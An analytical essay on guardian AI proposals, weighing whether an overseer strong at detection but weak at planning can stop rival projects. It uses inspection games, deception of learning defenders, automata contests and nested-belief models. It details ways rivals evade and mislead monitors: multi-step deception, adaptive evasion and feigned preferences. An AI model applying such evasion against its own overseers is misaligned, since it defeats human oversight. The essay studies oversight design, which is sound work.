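# How rivals could exploit a guardian AI that detects well but plans poorly

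## What a detection-specialised guardian is and where it may be weak

A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI system meant to prevent a short list of catastrophic acts, above all the building of dangerous rival AI. Most AI safety research tries to make one particular system safe, for instance by aligning it (giving it goals that match what people want) or by confining it to a closed environment. This doesn't stop a careless or hostile laboratory elsewhere from building a dangerous system. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) calls measures that make a single system safe local, and measures that keep every AI on Earth from becoming dangerous global. A guardian is a global measure because it watches everyone else and steps in when somebody starts to build what the rules forbid.

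Some people who propose guardian AIs want them to be far more capable than any human. Others prefer a detection-specialised guardian, which has superhuman surveillance and pattern recognition but limited ability to plan or to model opponents, because a system that cannot plan well will have trouble seizing power for itself. But a rival, meaning any state, firm, group or AI system that wants to do what the guardian forbids, may plan better than the guardian does.

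### The proposals

Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, gave the idea the name that later writers adopted. His AI Nanny would have general intelligence (the ability to handle any sort of problem, as people can) above the human level. He calls the margin mild, though he also compares it to the distance between humans and apes. Surveillance networks would feed it information from the whole planet, a huge force of robots would carry out its decisions, and it would choose the actions it calculated would best serve its goals. Those goals include preventing technologies that could stop it doing its work, and handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel gives the system strong inhibitions against altering its goals and against raising its own intelligence quickly, but he doesn't restrict its planning.

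Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny*, an undated manuscript with references up to 2018, keeps the purpose of Goertzel's nanny but changes the design. Turchin argues that if the nanny is itself a superintelligence, its makers must first learn to control a superintelligence, which is the problem they hoped to postpone. He therefore proposes narrow AI, systems that are good at particular tasks but lack general intelligence, whose strength would come from access to enormous amounts of data. This "AI police" would consist of monitoring instruments in every research centre capable of forbidden work and software that detects early signs of danger. In his view, intelligence agencies already do the same things, and the main difference is that the AI police would have no blind spots.

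The 2019 paper by Turchin and colleagues ranks four designs on a ladder. The lowest is a distributed surveillance system that has little intelligence but can still enforce a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a large data-driven system that relies more on stored knowledge than on quick reasoning, the third is a net of narrow AIs acting as police, and the highest is Goertzel's nanny. Turchin and colleagues suggest that if the top design were somewhat weaker, there might be a "Goldilocks" path, on which the system is strong enough to control research and people are still strong enough to control the system.

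A narrow AI can still be good at planning, though. Turchin's examples of narrow AI include game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, and he imagines a state using something similar to plan a nuclear war. Such a program would need a model of the world that it could treat as a game board, and he doubts that anyone could build a perfect one without general intelligence. He also thinks that a state that gained dominance through superior information could turn the same systems directly into AI police, whereas a program that wins at nuclear strategy would be no use for policing. This amounts to claiming that policing is mainly a matter of knowing things, which is plausible when rivals ignore the guardian but much less so when a rival plans around it.

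Eric Neyman's July 2025 proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, is at the other end of the scale. An ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI far more capable than people. The term "night-watchman" comes from the night-watchman state of political theory, which only protects its citizens from violence and theft. Neyman limits his system's purview to the same job between countries: it would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of competing superintelligences that are not aligned to it. He assumes that its builders already know how to align AI. He expects peacekeeping to be fairly easy because the night watchman would be by far the most capable AI in existence and would keep improving itself.

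In August 2026 the research group Forethought extended the idea to space in *A nightwatchman on every probe*. The paper builds on a suggestion in a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman with a decisive strategic advantage over the colony the probe founds. It would monitor industrial build-up, audit the use of computing power, and let no further probe leave without a copy of itself. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. A footnote in the paper quotes a suggestion that narrow ensembles of enforcement programs might do some or all of this work, but the main proposal does not limit the nightwatchman's planning ability.

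Of these four, only Turchin's caps the ability to plan. To seize power, a system would have to foresee resistance, conceal its purpose and put many actions in the right order. A system that can do little except recognise patterns is poorly equipped for any of that, whatever its goals turn out to be, so the cap offers some protection if alignment fails. Neyman does not need that protection because he assumes alignment. Forethought relies instead on provable guarantees about what the nightwatchman will enforce, and says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees. A designer who can neither assume alignment nor provide such guarantees has a real reason to accept a poorer planner.

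However, the insurance covers only risks from the machine itself. Turchin's route to AI police begins with a state that wins a decisive advantage and uses it to take over the world. He calls this plan dangerous and possibly immoral, and says he does not recommend it. Somebody also has to do the planning that the guardian cannot, presumably its owners in his version.

### From a signal to a stopped project

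To stop a forbidden project, a guardian must sense the first trace of it, infer the intent behind it, choose a response, and get that response carried out. The first trace might be a new data centre that begins to draw a great deal of electricity.

Sensing means recording power draw, chip deliveries and the people who come and go. Detection skill fully covers this step. Two numbers measure how well an overseer turns these records into alarms. Detection probability is the chance that a violation raises an alarm in time to matter, so an alarm the day after a dangerous system starts running counts as a miss. The false-alarm rate is the chance that innocent activity raises an alarm.

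The value of an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how common violations are among everything the guardian monitors. Suppose it watches a million projects, ten of them forbidden, with a detection probability of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag about ten forbidden projects and about 10,000 innocent ones. Roughly one alarm in a thousand is real, and something or somebody has to work out which.

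Pattern recognition helps a great deal in inferring intent if the new data centre resembles earlier violations. It helps less if the owners have disguised the place as a weather-forecasting centre. The guardian then has to work out why someone would want the evidence to look this way, which it can't learn from a catalogue of past patterns. Critics raised a similar difficulty with Goertzel when they asked how his AI nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself. He replied that the nanny would be much smarter than people, and compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. That reply depends entirely on general intelligence, so it doesn't apply to a detection-specialised guardian. Even for Goertzel's nanny it works only while the rivals are human, and he concedes elsewhere that someone might get past its defences and build an AI of comparable power.

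Choosing a response is harder still for a weak planner. The guardian could warn the owners, send inspectors, cut the power, or wait and gather more evidence. The rival learns something from each of these and changes what it does next. An agent's strategic depth is how many moves ahead, and how many layers of "what the other expects me to do", it can take into account. A smuggler who avoids the guarded road is thinking one layer deep. A customs officer who expects this and waits on the side road is thinking two layers deep, and a smuggler who expects the officer there and takes the main road is thinking three. Detection skill adds nothing to this reasoning, but it does support fixed rules. One such rule, "inspect after every alarm", requires no strategic depth and may often be good enough.

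Someone must then carry out the response. Goertzel's nanny has robots to do this, and Neyman's night watchman can destroy an invader's weapons by itself. Neyman also sketches weaker arrangements. In one, separate systems decide on an action, check that it falls within the night watchman's purview, and perform it. In another, the night watchman has no force of its own and must rely on diplomacy.

A narrow guardian would probably depend on people at most points. Futurism's *Big Brother* describes a surveillance scheme of this kind from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems monitor the stream, and human "freedom officers" step in when the AI systems find signs of a civilisation-destroying technology. The enforcement chain is the series of steps between raising an alarm and stopping a violation, and people carry out many of them.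 Detection skill lets the guardian check whether anyone has acted on its alarm, but does not ensure that anyone will.

### Four suspected weaknesses

Multi-step deception consists of moves that look harmless individually and serve their purpose only in combination. For example, a company might let inspectors find a minor breach at one site, apologise, and accept years of close attention there while it pursues the project that matters elsewhere. The guardian may record each event correctly and still miss their combined purpose.

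A slow or distributed project need not involve any such trick. Twenty institutes might each do a small part of the forbidden work over ten years, with no part large enough to raise an alarm.

Adaptive evasion means changing behaviour in response to what is known about a detector. Drivers do it when they brake for a speed camera they know about and accelerate once they have passed it. The camera measures every car accurately, but its records are poor evidence of how fast people drive on the rest of the road. People can evade written rules in the same way. Forethought warns that rogue actors will find ways around the letter of the nightwatchman's code if it is too minimal, even though the nightwatchman is a superintelligence. A guardian that can only match behaviour against a list would presumably be easier to evade.

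A rival could instead target the enforcement chain. Suppose the guardian raises a correct alarm, but the minister who must sign the order owes his position to the suspected company. He asks for another review, and the project finishes in the meantime. Turchin worries about a worse case, in which corrupt officials take over the government that owns the AI police and run it for private profit.

### Failing to see and failing to understand

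A guardian can miss an underground laboratory because it has no sensor nearby. It can also miss a violation at the supposed weather centre, even though it has the centre's electricity bills, purchase orders and staff list, because it fails to understand what they imply together. Only the second failure is a planning weakness. The test is whether a first-rate strategist given the same records would find the violation. If so, the guardian lacked understanding, but if the records hold no trace of the violation, it needed more sensors or better-placed ones.

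Turchin promises a police force without blind spots, which would address only the failure to see threats. He is not sure of even that, since he notes that overcentralised systems often have a blind spot in the centre. He also concedes that a world government without advanced AI might be unable to foresee new risks, which is much closer to a failure to understand them.

Not all of the suspected weaknesses are clearly weaknesses of planning. Multi-step deception is the clearest case. The twenty institutes are a doubtful one, because if their traces are all on file and look suspicious only when pooled, the remedy may be better statistics, which a detection-specialised guardian could be very good at. In adaptive evasion, the guardian often fails to see the rival because it has moved to where there are no sensors, but the guardian had first failed to expect the move. With the compromised minister,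 the guardian has seen and understood the problem, but nobody acts on it. Strong planners can also fail for reasons that have little to do with planning. Forethought points out that identical nightwatchmen would all share any bug, while a variety of designs makes it more likely that at least one of them has a flaw.

People disagree about whether a guardian has to plan as well as its rivals to stop them, and observation can't settle the question because nobody has built a guardian. The evidence is indirect and comes from mathematical models of inspection, statistics, experiments that set weaker AI overseers against stronger opponents, and the records of arms inspectors and network defenders. All of these sources are somewhat misleading. Mathematical models fix the rules in advance, but real rivals look for moves that the rules left out. Human inspectors both detect and plan, so it is hard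 to tell which skill explains their successes and failures. The history of hidden projects includes only those that somebody eventually found.

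## Theory of inspection: what a simple overseer can guarantee

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector with a limited number of inspections faces a party that may violate a rule. Dresher (1962) developed one of the first in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. One of his examples was a ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers record many tremors, any of which might be an earthquake or a hidden explosion, and inspectors can visit only some of the sites. Dresher worked out how they should spread their visits.

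These games matter for a detection-specialised guardian because the inspector in them needs to understand little. It follows a short rule, and we can calculate the worst average result that rule allows, however far ahead the other side plans.

### Dresher's game

The game lasts n periods, and the inspector has m inspections to use. The other side may violate the rule in at most one period. It sees every inspection, so it always knows how many are left. In each period, however, it must decide whether to violate before it learns whether the inspector is coming. An inspection in the same period as a violation always exposes it. The inspector scores +1 for a catch, −1 for a missed violation and 0 if the other side complies throughout. The game is zero-sum, so the other side's score is the negative of the inspector's.

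Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler, and the smallest interesting case is easiest to follow in that form. There are two nights and one patrol. These are the officer's scores, depending on what each side does on the first night:

| First night | Smuggler crosses | Smuggler waits |
|---|---|---|
| Officer patrols | +1 | −1 |
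| Officer saves the patrol | −1 | 0 |

The right-hand column depends on the second night. If the officer has already used the patrol, the smuggler crosses freely and the officer scores −1. If the officer still has it, he will certainly use it, so the smuggler stays home and the officer scores 0.

If the smuggler knows which night the officer will patrol, the smuggler can cross on the other, so the officer has to choose at random. Let p be the chance that the officer patrols on the first night. If the smuggler crosses that night, the officer's average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the smuggler waits, it is −p. The first score rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. Setting 2p − 1 = −p gives p = 1/3 and an average score of −1/3.

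Patrolling on the first night with probability 1/3 is the officer's maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed average whatever the opponent does. If the smuggler crosses on the first night with probability 1/3, the officer cannot average better than the guaranteed −1/3, so game theorists call −1/3 the value of the game.

When both sides play this way, the smuggler gets through 4/9 of the time, the officer catches him 1/9 of the time, and he does not cross in the remaining 4/9. The value of the game is the difference between the first two probabilities. If the cargo could cause a catastrophe, the smuggler's 4/9 chance of getting through matters far more than that difference, because catching one shipment does not make up for missing another.

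With three nights and one patrol, the officer who saves the patrol while the smuggler waits is left with the two-night game, worth −1/3. Crossing at once still gives 2p − 1, but waiting now gives −p − (1 − p)/3. These are equal at p = 1/4, and the value is −1/2. Each longer game can use the answer to the shorter one in this way, which is why the method is called recursive. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the general formula, which he traces to Dresher:

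v(n, m) = −C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For one patrol, the formula gives −1/(1 + 2) over two nights and −2/(1 + 3) over three, which match the direct calculations. In von Stengel's solution, an officer with a single patrol uses it with probability 1/(n + 1) on each night except the last, and with probability 2/(n + 1) on the last night.

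### Why the opponent's cleverness does not matter

At every stage, the best probability of inspecting depends only on how many periods and inspections are left. The two-night game shows why the smuggler's intelligence does not help him. At p = 1/3, crossing and waiting give him the same average result, so he gains nothing by choosing carefully between them, even if he knows the officer's strategy and reasons many steps ahead. He could gain only by learning the result of the random draw in advance. A guardian that plays this way can therefore publish its probabilities, provided that it keeps each draw secret. It also needs to remember only two numbers, so limits on memory and nested reasoning, which can be a serious disadvantage in other games, do not harm it here.

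Von Stengel extends the result to a rival that plans several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which completes a bomb. After a period without an inspection, the inspector does not know whether a theft took place, but the best policy is the same however much material has been stolen. Von Stengel looked for an intuitive reason for this and concluded that the algebra of the proof was the best explanation he had.

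But he proves that the policy is independent of the rival's progress only if the penalty for each attempted violation is proportional to its reward. If the last theft is worth a hundred times as much as the first, the penalty for attempting it must be a hundred times as large. A rival close to completing a dangerous AI might expect a prize far larger than any penalty a court or an inspectorate could impose. In that case, the best probability of inspecting depends on how far the rival has got, and the guardian would have to estimate that from incomplete evidence.

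### Commitment

A score of +1 for a catch makes little sense for an overseer that aims to prevent violations, since a catch means that deterrence has failed. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) drops the zero-sum assumption and lets the inspector use commitment, which means announcing a policy in advance and being bound to follow it. Here the policy is the odds of inspection. The other side cannot make a matching announcement, because it has promised to comply and can hardly declare that it will not.

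Suppose that the officer now loses 1/2 when he catches the smuggler and still loses 1 when he misses a crossing, while the smuggler's scores stay the same. Without commitment, von Stengel's formulas still give a 1/3 probability that the officer patrols on the first night, and a 2/3 probability that the smuggler crosses that night. The officer loses 2/3 on average, and the smuggler gets through 5/9 of the time. If the officer commits to the same 1/3 probability, the smuggler waits on the first night and crosses on the second only if the officer has already used the patrol. The officer's average loss and the smuggler's chance of getting through both fall to 1/3.

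At exactly 1/3 the smuggler is indifferent, but we can assume he waits. The officer could commit to slightly more than 1/3, which would make the smuggler strictly prefer waiting and leave the officer almost as well off.

However, the officer must be committed to his plan in advance. Once he is confident that the smuggler will wait, he is tempted to save the patrol for the second night, and a smuggler who foresees this will cross on the first. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel, with odds that the other side can verify, to decide when to inspect. A machine that can only follow a published rule suits this role well, and a guardian that reconsidered every case might be less convincing. The machine's owners would also have to be committed to the rule, since they could overrule the machine.

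Under commitment, the rival complies for as long as any inspections remain and violates once they have run out. The size of the value then has a simple meaning, the chance that they run out too early. The formulas give these figures for ten periods when the penalty for a violation equals its reward:

| Inspections available | Chance of inspecting in the first period | Chance that a violation succeeds |
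|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 82% |
| 3 | 26% | 48% |
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 7 | 48% | 4% |
| 9 | 50% | 0.1% |

A guaranteed result can thus be very bad. With one inspection for ten periods, the best possible policy fails four times out of five, and a brilliant inspector would do no better against a competent opponent. More inspections improve the guarantee. A guardian with cameras and power meters everywhere might have plenty of easy observations and still be short of harder ones, such as visits by people who can open a locked room.

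### When the overseer learns from its opponent

The maximin strategy ignores what the opponent wants, which can be wasteful. If an attacker cares much more about one target than another, a defender who knows this can move the guards accordingly. Researchers study such problems as Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a random schedule of protection and an attacker observes the odds before choosing a target. Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used scheduling systems based on these games. When the defender does not know the attacker's preferences, an algorithm can learn them by trying a series of schedules and watching how the attacker responds.

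*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows what happens if the attacker responds dishonestly. In its example, one guard protects two targets, A and B. A successful attack on either costs the defender 1. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failed one. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker then expects 3/4 from either target, and the defender can make him prefer A by guarding it very slightly less. An attack on A succeeds only about a quarter of the time, so the defender loses about 1/4 on average.

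Now suppose that the attacker always behaves as if A were worth 1 to him. The defender concludes that the two targets are equally attractive to him and divides the guard's time equally between them. The attacker attacks A, which doubles his average gain to 3/2 and the defender's loss to 1/2. More observation would not help the defender, because the attacker behaves exactly like one who does value the targets equally.

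The even split is also the defender's maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker in these games can always do as well as possible by steering the defender to a maximin strategy. They also prove that if the maximin strategy gives every target some protection but none complete protection, every optimal deception leads there. One way for the attacker to steer the defender is to pretend that its interests are exactly opposed to the defender's. The best reply to such an opponent is the maximin strategy, which the defender could have calculated without observing anyone.

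Later work removes some of the restrictions. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the follower, who moves second, can always compute the best or very nearly best false preferences to display, even when there are infinitely many to choose from. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) covers a leader that repeats whatever has worked well, without trying to infer the follower's preferences. A follower who knows what this leader is rewarded for can mislead it too.

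A learner can be vulnerable even when it moves second. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the follower learns instead of the leader. The leader rewards one of the follower's actions until it looks attractive, then changes its own behaviour so that the action is no longer the follower's best choice. The paper does not claim that this benefits the leader in every game.

A guardian driven back to the maximin strategy loses only the benefit of learning and keeps the guarantee it started with. But that guarantee holds only while the attacker keeps up the pretence. Gan and colleagues leave out the case where he drops it, arguing that the defender would notice and the interaction would become more complicated. That is reasonable for an airport that faces many small attempts, but noticing afterwards is of little use if a single violation is catastrophic.

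With the paper's own numbers, an attacker who pretends that B is worth 3 and A only 1 will lead the defender to guard B three quarters of the time. A sudden attack on A then succeeds with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 under the maximin strategy. A cautious overseer could keep every target's protection at or above the maximin level whatever it learns, but with one guard and two equally valuable targets, it would then have to ignore what it has learned.

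### Planning for deception in advance

Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit beforehand to a policy, a rule that converts whatever it learns into a schedule. A naive defender's policy is to play the best reply to the preferences it has observed. The defender can do better by always guarding B slightly less than it would under that best reply. An attacker who pretends to value the targets equally must then attack B or give himself away, and he earns about 1/2 instead of the 3/4 he would have earned by being honest.

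The experiments compared policies by a worst-case ratio between what the defender gets and what it would have got from a truthful attacker, in randomly generated games with up to 100 possible types of attacker. When all the types were random, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception, and the best policy was only slightly better than the naive one. When every game also included a type with interests exactly opposed to the defender's, the other types could gain by imitating it. The best policy then did much better than the naive one, and sometimes recovered almost everything the defender had lost to deception. A guardian should expect to be in the second situation, because one of the types it has to consider is a rival bent on doing exactly what the guardian forbids.

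A second paper, *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), gives a more exact figure for the gain. It describes a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who chooses one to raid. Depending on black-market prices, the poacher either strongly prefers the first area or values both equally, and the two cases are equally likely. If the poacher is honest, the ranger's average score is 1/4. If the poacher with the strong preference imitates the other kind, a trusting ranger's average falls to 0. The ranger can prevent this by shifting the patrols slightly, so that anyone who claims to value the areas equally has to raid the second one. The poacher then gains nothing by imitating, and the ranger's average recovers to 0.2475, 99% of the honest result.

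In their simulations, Gan and colleagues found that a leader who trusted an opponent like the poacher usually lost little on average, although the loss grew with the number of types the leader had to allow for. They also constructed one game where a leader who ignores deception does worse by an unlimited factor, and another where deception leaves both sides better off. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) also has mixed results. For a particular class of games, it derives a minimum loss that a follower with limited room to manipulate can force on any learner. A simple learning rule comes close to that minimum if the follower is roughly rational, and in one example the manipulation corrects an error in the leader's estimates.

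The remedies need foresight, but the guardian's designers can supply it by working out the policy beforehand. The guardian can then look up the answer, much as the customs officer can look up his odds. The designers would have to list the types of rival it might meet, which can be demanding. For general games of this kind, the second paper proves that even finding a policy close to the best is computationally intractable when there are many types, under a standard assumption in computer science. For security games with a finite list of types, the first paper gives a fast method. It also gives a rougher method for cases where nobody can write the list, and in tests this usually did better than the naive policy and worse than the best one.

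### What the models take for granted

In all these games, both sides know the rules, including what counts as a violation and what each outcome is worth to the overseer. The inspection games also assume that a violation happens in one identifiable period, which leaves out projects that spread their violations thinly over years. Most of them have a single inspectee, and *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) found very few models with more than one. A guardian, however, would watch thousands of organisations at once.

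The list of places to inspect is fixed as well. A security game has a set number of targets and doesn't model attacks on anything else. Real inspectors have faced this limit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the main American–Soviet and American–Russian missile treaties since 1987, under which inspectors visited only the facilities that each side had declared. The treaties left finding secret facilities to satellites and other means. If a violation happens at an unlisted site, the officer's odds of inspecting are irrelevant, and the result is −1 however many inspections remain. Good sensors could help by adding sites to the list, which is the work a detection-specialised guardian should do best.

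Dresher's inspector also never makes a mistake once on the spot. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing, in which an overseer can raise false alarms and miss real violations. The overseer sets a tolerable false-alarm rate, then chooses the test that misses least often when the violator uses the hardest method to detect. The overseer does not need to guess which method a particular rival will use, but it does need a complete list of methods.

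Finally, a catch ends Dresher's game, and the penalty follows automatically. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the condition for such a penalty to deter. Let l be the profit from an undetected violation, f the fine, and λ the chance that an inspection exposes a violation. Even a rival that is sure of being inspected will comply only if λf is greater than (1 − λ)l. If the profit is a hundred times the fine, λ must exceed 99%. If the rival expects nobody to collect the fine, f is effectively zero, and no detection probability short of certainty will deter it.

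## Theory of unequal strategists: how much extra depth is worth

In the inspection games, a customs officer who follows fixed odds does equally well against a dull smuggler and a brilliant one. Strategic skill can matter more in other games, but two bodies of theory seem to disagree about how much. In repeated games between simple machines, a player can have far more memory than its opponent and gain almost nothing from it. In models of nested beliefs ("she thinks that I think she is bluffing"), one extra layer can be enough to exploit an opponent throughout the game.

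### Contests between machines of different sizes

Game theorists often represent a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. More states allow more complicated strategies, so the number of states is a rough measure of strategic ability.

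Odds and evens is the simplest game in which this matters. Two players each show 0 or 1 at the same time. The matcher wins the round if the numbers are equal, and the dodger wins if they differ. They play forever, and each tries to win the largest possible share of rounds. Suppose the dodger has n states and the matcher has more.

Elchanan Ben-Porath published the central results in 1993, and *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) restates and sharpens them. Each player secretly picks a machine before play starts, and may pick it at random. Ben-Porath proved that if the matcher's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with n, its advantage shrinks to zero as n increases. In the limit, a matcher with n¹⁰ states does no better than one with n. The same result holds for every zero-sum game.

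A matcher with enough states can win all but a finite number of rounds against every dodger with n states. Ben-Porath's estimate of the number required was about 5 × 10⁶⁰ against a dodger with 20 states. Makarov reduced the requirement to 2ⁿ multiplied by a polynomial in n, and proved that the matcher cannot succeed with many fewer than 2ⁿ states.

The 2ⁿ comes from the number of different patterns a dodger can play. A dodger with 20 states can arrange them in a ring, with a 0 or a 1 on each, and move one step round the ring every time it loses. A matcher that keeps winning has to repeat the same 20 digits, so it needs a loop of states that produces them. Loops for different patterns cannot share a state, because a winning matcher always continues in the same way from a given state. Leaving out rotations and patterns that repeat within the ring, there are 52,377 patterns, so the matcher needs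 52,377 loops of at least 20 states each. That makes at least 1,047,540 states, just under 2²⁰.

The matcher beats every dodger by trial and error. It plays as if it faced one particular machine, and after a loss it switches to another. Ben-Porath's matcher works through every possible dodger, and there are about 2 × 10⁵⁹ dodgers with 20 states. Makarov's works through only the ways a dodger can behave while it is losing, which number fewer than 84 million. His proof implies that about 20 trillion states are enough, so the smallest matcher that works has between a million and 20 trillion states.

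Twenty states take less than five bits of memory, and a million take about twenty bits. Each bit added to the dodger's memory roughly doubles the memory the matcher needs. Against a dodger with 300 bits, enough to store a sentence of about forty letters, the matcher would need around 2³⁰⁰ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, add that working out an unknown automaton from its behaviour is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

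However, the dodger is safe only while its design is secret. These are the requirements for beating a dodger with 20 states:

| What the matcher does not know | States the matcher needs |
|---|---|
| Nothing: it knows the whole machine | 20 at most |
| Only the state the dodger starts in | 400 at most |
| Everything except the number of states | 1,047,540 at least |

A guardian with a huge memory but a known design could therefore be easy to beat, while a tiny machine picked at random from a vast number of possible machines could be very hard to beat.

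### Fresh randomness

A dodger that can flip a fair coin before each round doesn't need to keep its design secret. The matcher has to choose its number without seeing the coin, so it wins half of the rounds on average whatever it does. Its memory and depth of reasoning don't matter, just as the smuggler's cleverness didn't matter in the inspection games.

Ben-Porath's machines cannot do this, because they are deterministic once play begins. The only randomness is in the choice of machine, and because each machine has a finite number of states, its play eventually repeats. His theorems are therefore about how long a fixed amount of secret randomness can last against an opponent trying to learn it. An overseer with a physical source of random numbers does not have this limit, because it can keep drawing new ones.

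The maximin strategy in this game is to flip a coin, so a dodger who plays it wins only half of the rounds, even against a matcher who always shows 0.

One objection is that random choice may itself be too complicated for a limited player. Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, reply that the agent who plays may be limited while the person who chooses its strategy is not. Their example is an employer who thinks hard about how to train salespeople, who then follow their training. A guardian's designers could likewise choose its strategy and leave the guardian to follow it.

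Hernández and Solan study players who want a good average result but incur a penalty for every memory state they use. In the equilibria they construct, each player chooses its machine at random to hide its strategy, and both sides carry out their punishments once at the start of play. Without this opening, a player could save memory by switching to a machine that cannot punish, and nothing would then deter the other side. The owners of a guardian might face a similar temptation to cut sanctions they have never had to use. For zero-sum games with a penalty on memory, Hernández and Solan leave open the possibility that the result depends on which player has more computing power.

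### Models of other minds

Depth of mentalising, unlike memory, measures how many nested models of other minds an agent can hold. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses a scheme in which an agent of depth −1 reacts to events without modelling anyone. An agent of depth 0 assumes its opponent has depth −1, an agent of depth 1 assumes its opponent has depth 0, and so on.

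An agent chooses a move by simulating the opponent it assumes it is facing. This includes simulating the opponent's own simulation of the agent, and so on, until a fixed guess about behaviour ends the chain. Every agent in such a model believes that it reasons more deeply than its opponent, as Albrecht and Stone point out, so at least one of the two must be wrong.

Suppose a guardian has depth 0 and a rival has depth 1. The rival's plan depends on a complete model of how the guardian reasons. To predict the plan, the guardian would need the same model, which is a complete model of itself, including its current reasoning about the rival. Each attempt to complete the model adds more reasoning that the model has to include. Alon and colleagues regard this as a logical limit on all frameworks of this kind.

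Better data do not remove the limit. The guardian has a list of possible explanations for what it sees and adjusts their probabilities as evidence comes in. If the true explanation is not on the list, more evidence may only increase the guardian's confidence in a false one.

Alon and colleagues' main test is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver has depth 0 and believes the sender is one of three types. One type makes offers at random. The other two are bargainers that start low and raise their offers after a refusal, up to a limit. Refusing can earn the receiver more against a bargainer but never against a random sender, so a receiver that believes the offers are random accepts all of them.

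A sender of depth 1 exploits this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargainer would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver continues to accept them, because a random sender is as likely to produce a string of low offers as any other string. The receiver stays mistaken for all 12 rounds, and the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's preferences.

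The other test is zero-sum. Chance selects one of two payoff tables, and the row player may know which. The column player never does, and neither side sees any scores until the 12 rounds are over. These are the row player's gains, which are also the column player's losses:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| First table, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Second table, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
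| Second table, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player who knows that the first table applies prefers the top row, which scores more on average. A column player of depth 0 interprets this correctly, chooses the middle column and loses nothing. But a row player of depth 1 begins with the bottom row, as if the second table applied. This deceives the depth-0 column player, who moves to the left column and loses 4 points a round. The gap between the two players' scores averaged 7 points, close to the maximum of 8 for a single round. A column player of depth 2 recognises the trick, chooses the right column and takes 2 points a round from the row player.

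### Noticing what one cannot explain

Alon and colleagues propose a remedy that lets the shallower player notice that something is wrong without working out what. In the ultimatum game, the receiver first simulates many games against each type of sender on its list. The simulations show how varied the offers should be and how much the receiver should have earned by each round.

After every round, the receiver compresses the record of real offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and checks whether it shrinks by about as much as the simulated records. A long run of similar low offers compresses better than random offers do, so this check may expose a sender that only pretends to be random. The receiver also checks whether its total earnings fall within the simulated range. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check. When no types are left, it concludes that its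 opponent is outside its models.

It then stops acting on its beliefs and adopts a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game it refuses all further offers, which leaves both sides with nothing. In the zero-sum game it plays the maximin strategy. A deeper opponent can foresee this response, so the remedy can deter deception as well as interrupt it.

In one pair of settings, the remedy cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. Senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers more and keep the receiver's total earnings plausible. In the zero-sum game, Alon and colleagues used the remedy to protect the depth-1 row player against the depth-2 column player. The row player noticed that its opponent's moves did not match what it expected and switched to honest play. The column player adapted, and both finished with zero.

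The settings trade missed violations against false alarms. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations in the ultimatum game, and none was best against every kind of sender. Strict settings made the receiver reject senders that really were random, so it lost income needlessly. Against one of the deceptive senders, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half.

Alon and colleagues also admit that a deeper agent can predict exactly when the alarm will go off and plan around it. They claim only that the alarm limits what the deceiver can gain, because to avoid setting it off, the deceiver must behave more like the honest player it imitates.

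That helps when the gains from deception build up over many rounds. A sender that wants more than its share has to take it a little at a time, and every round affects the receiver's total. A rival that needs only one successful violation could behave normally until then, leaving no sign in the totals. Alon and colleagues say the framework should guard against a last-minute betrayal, but neither of their tests covers one.

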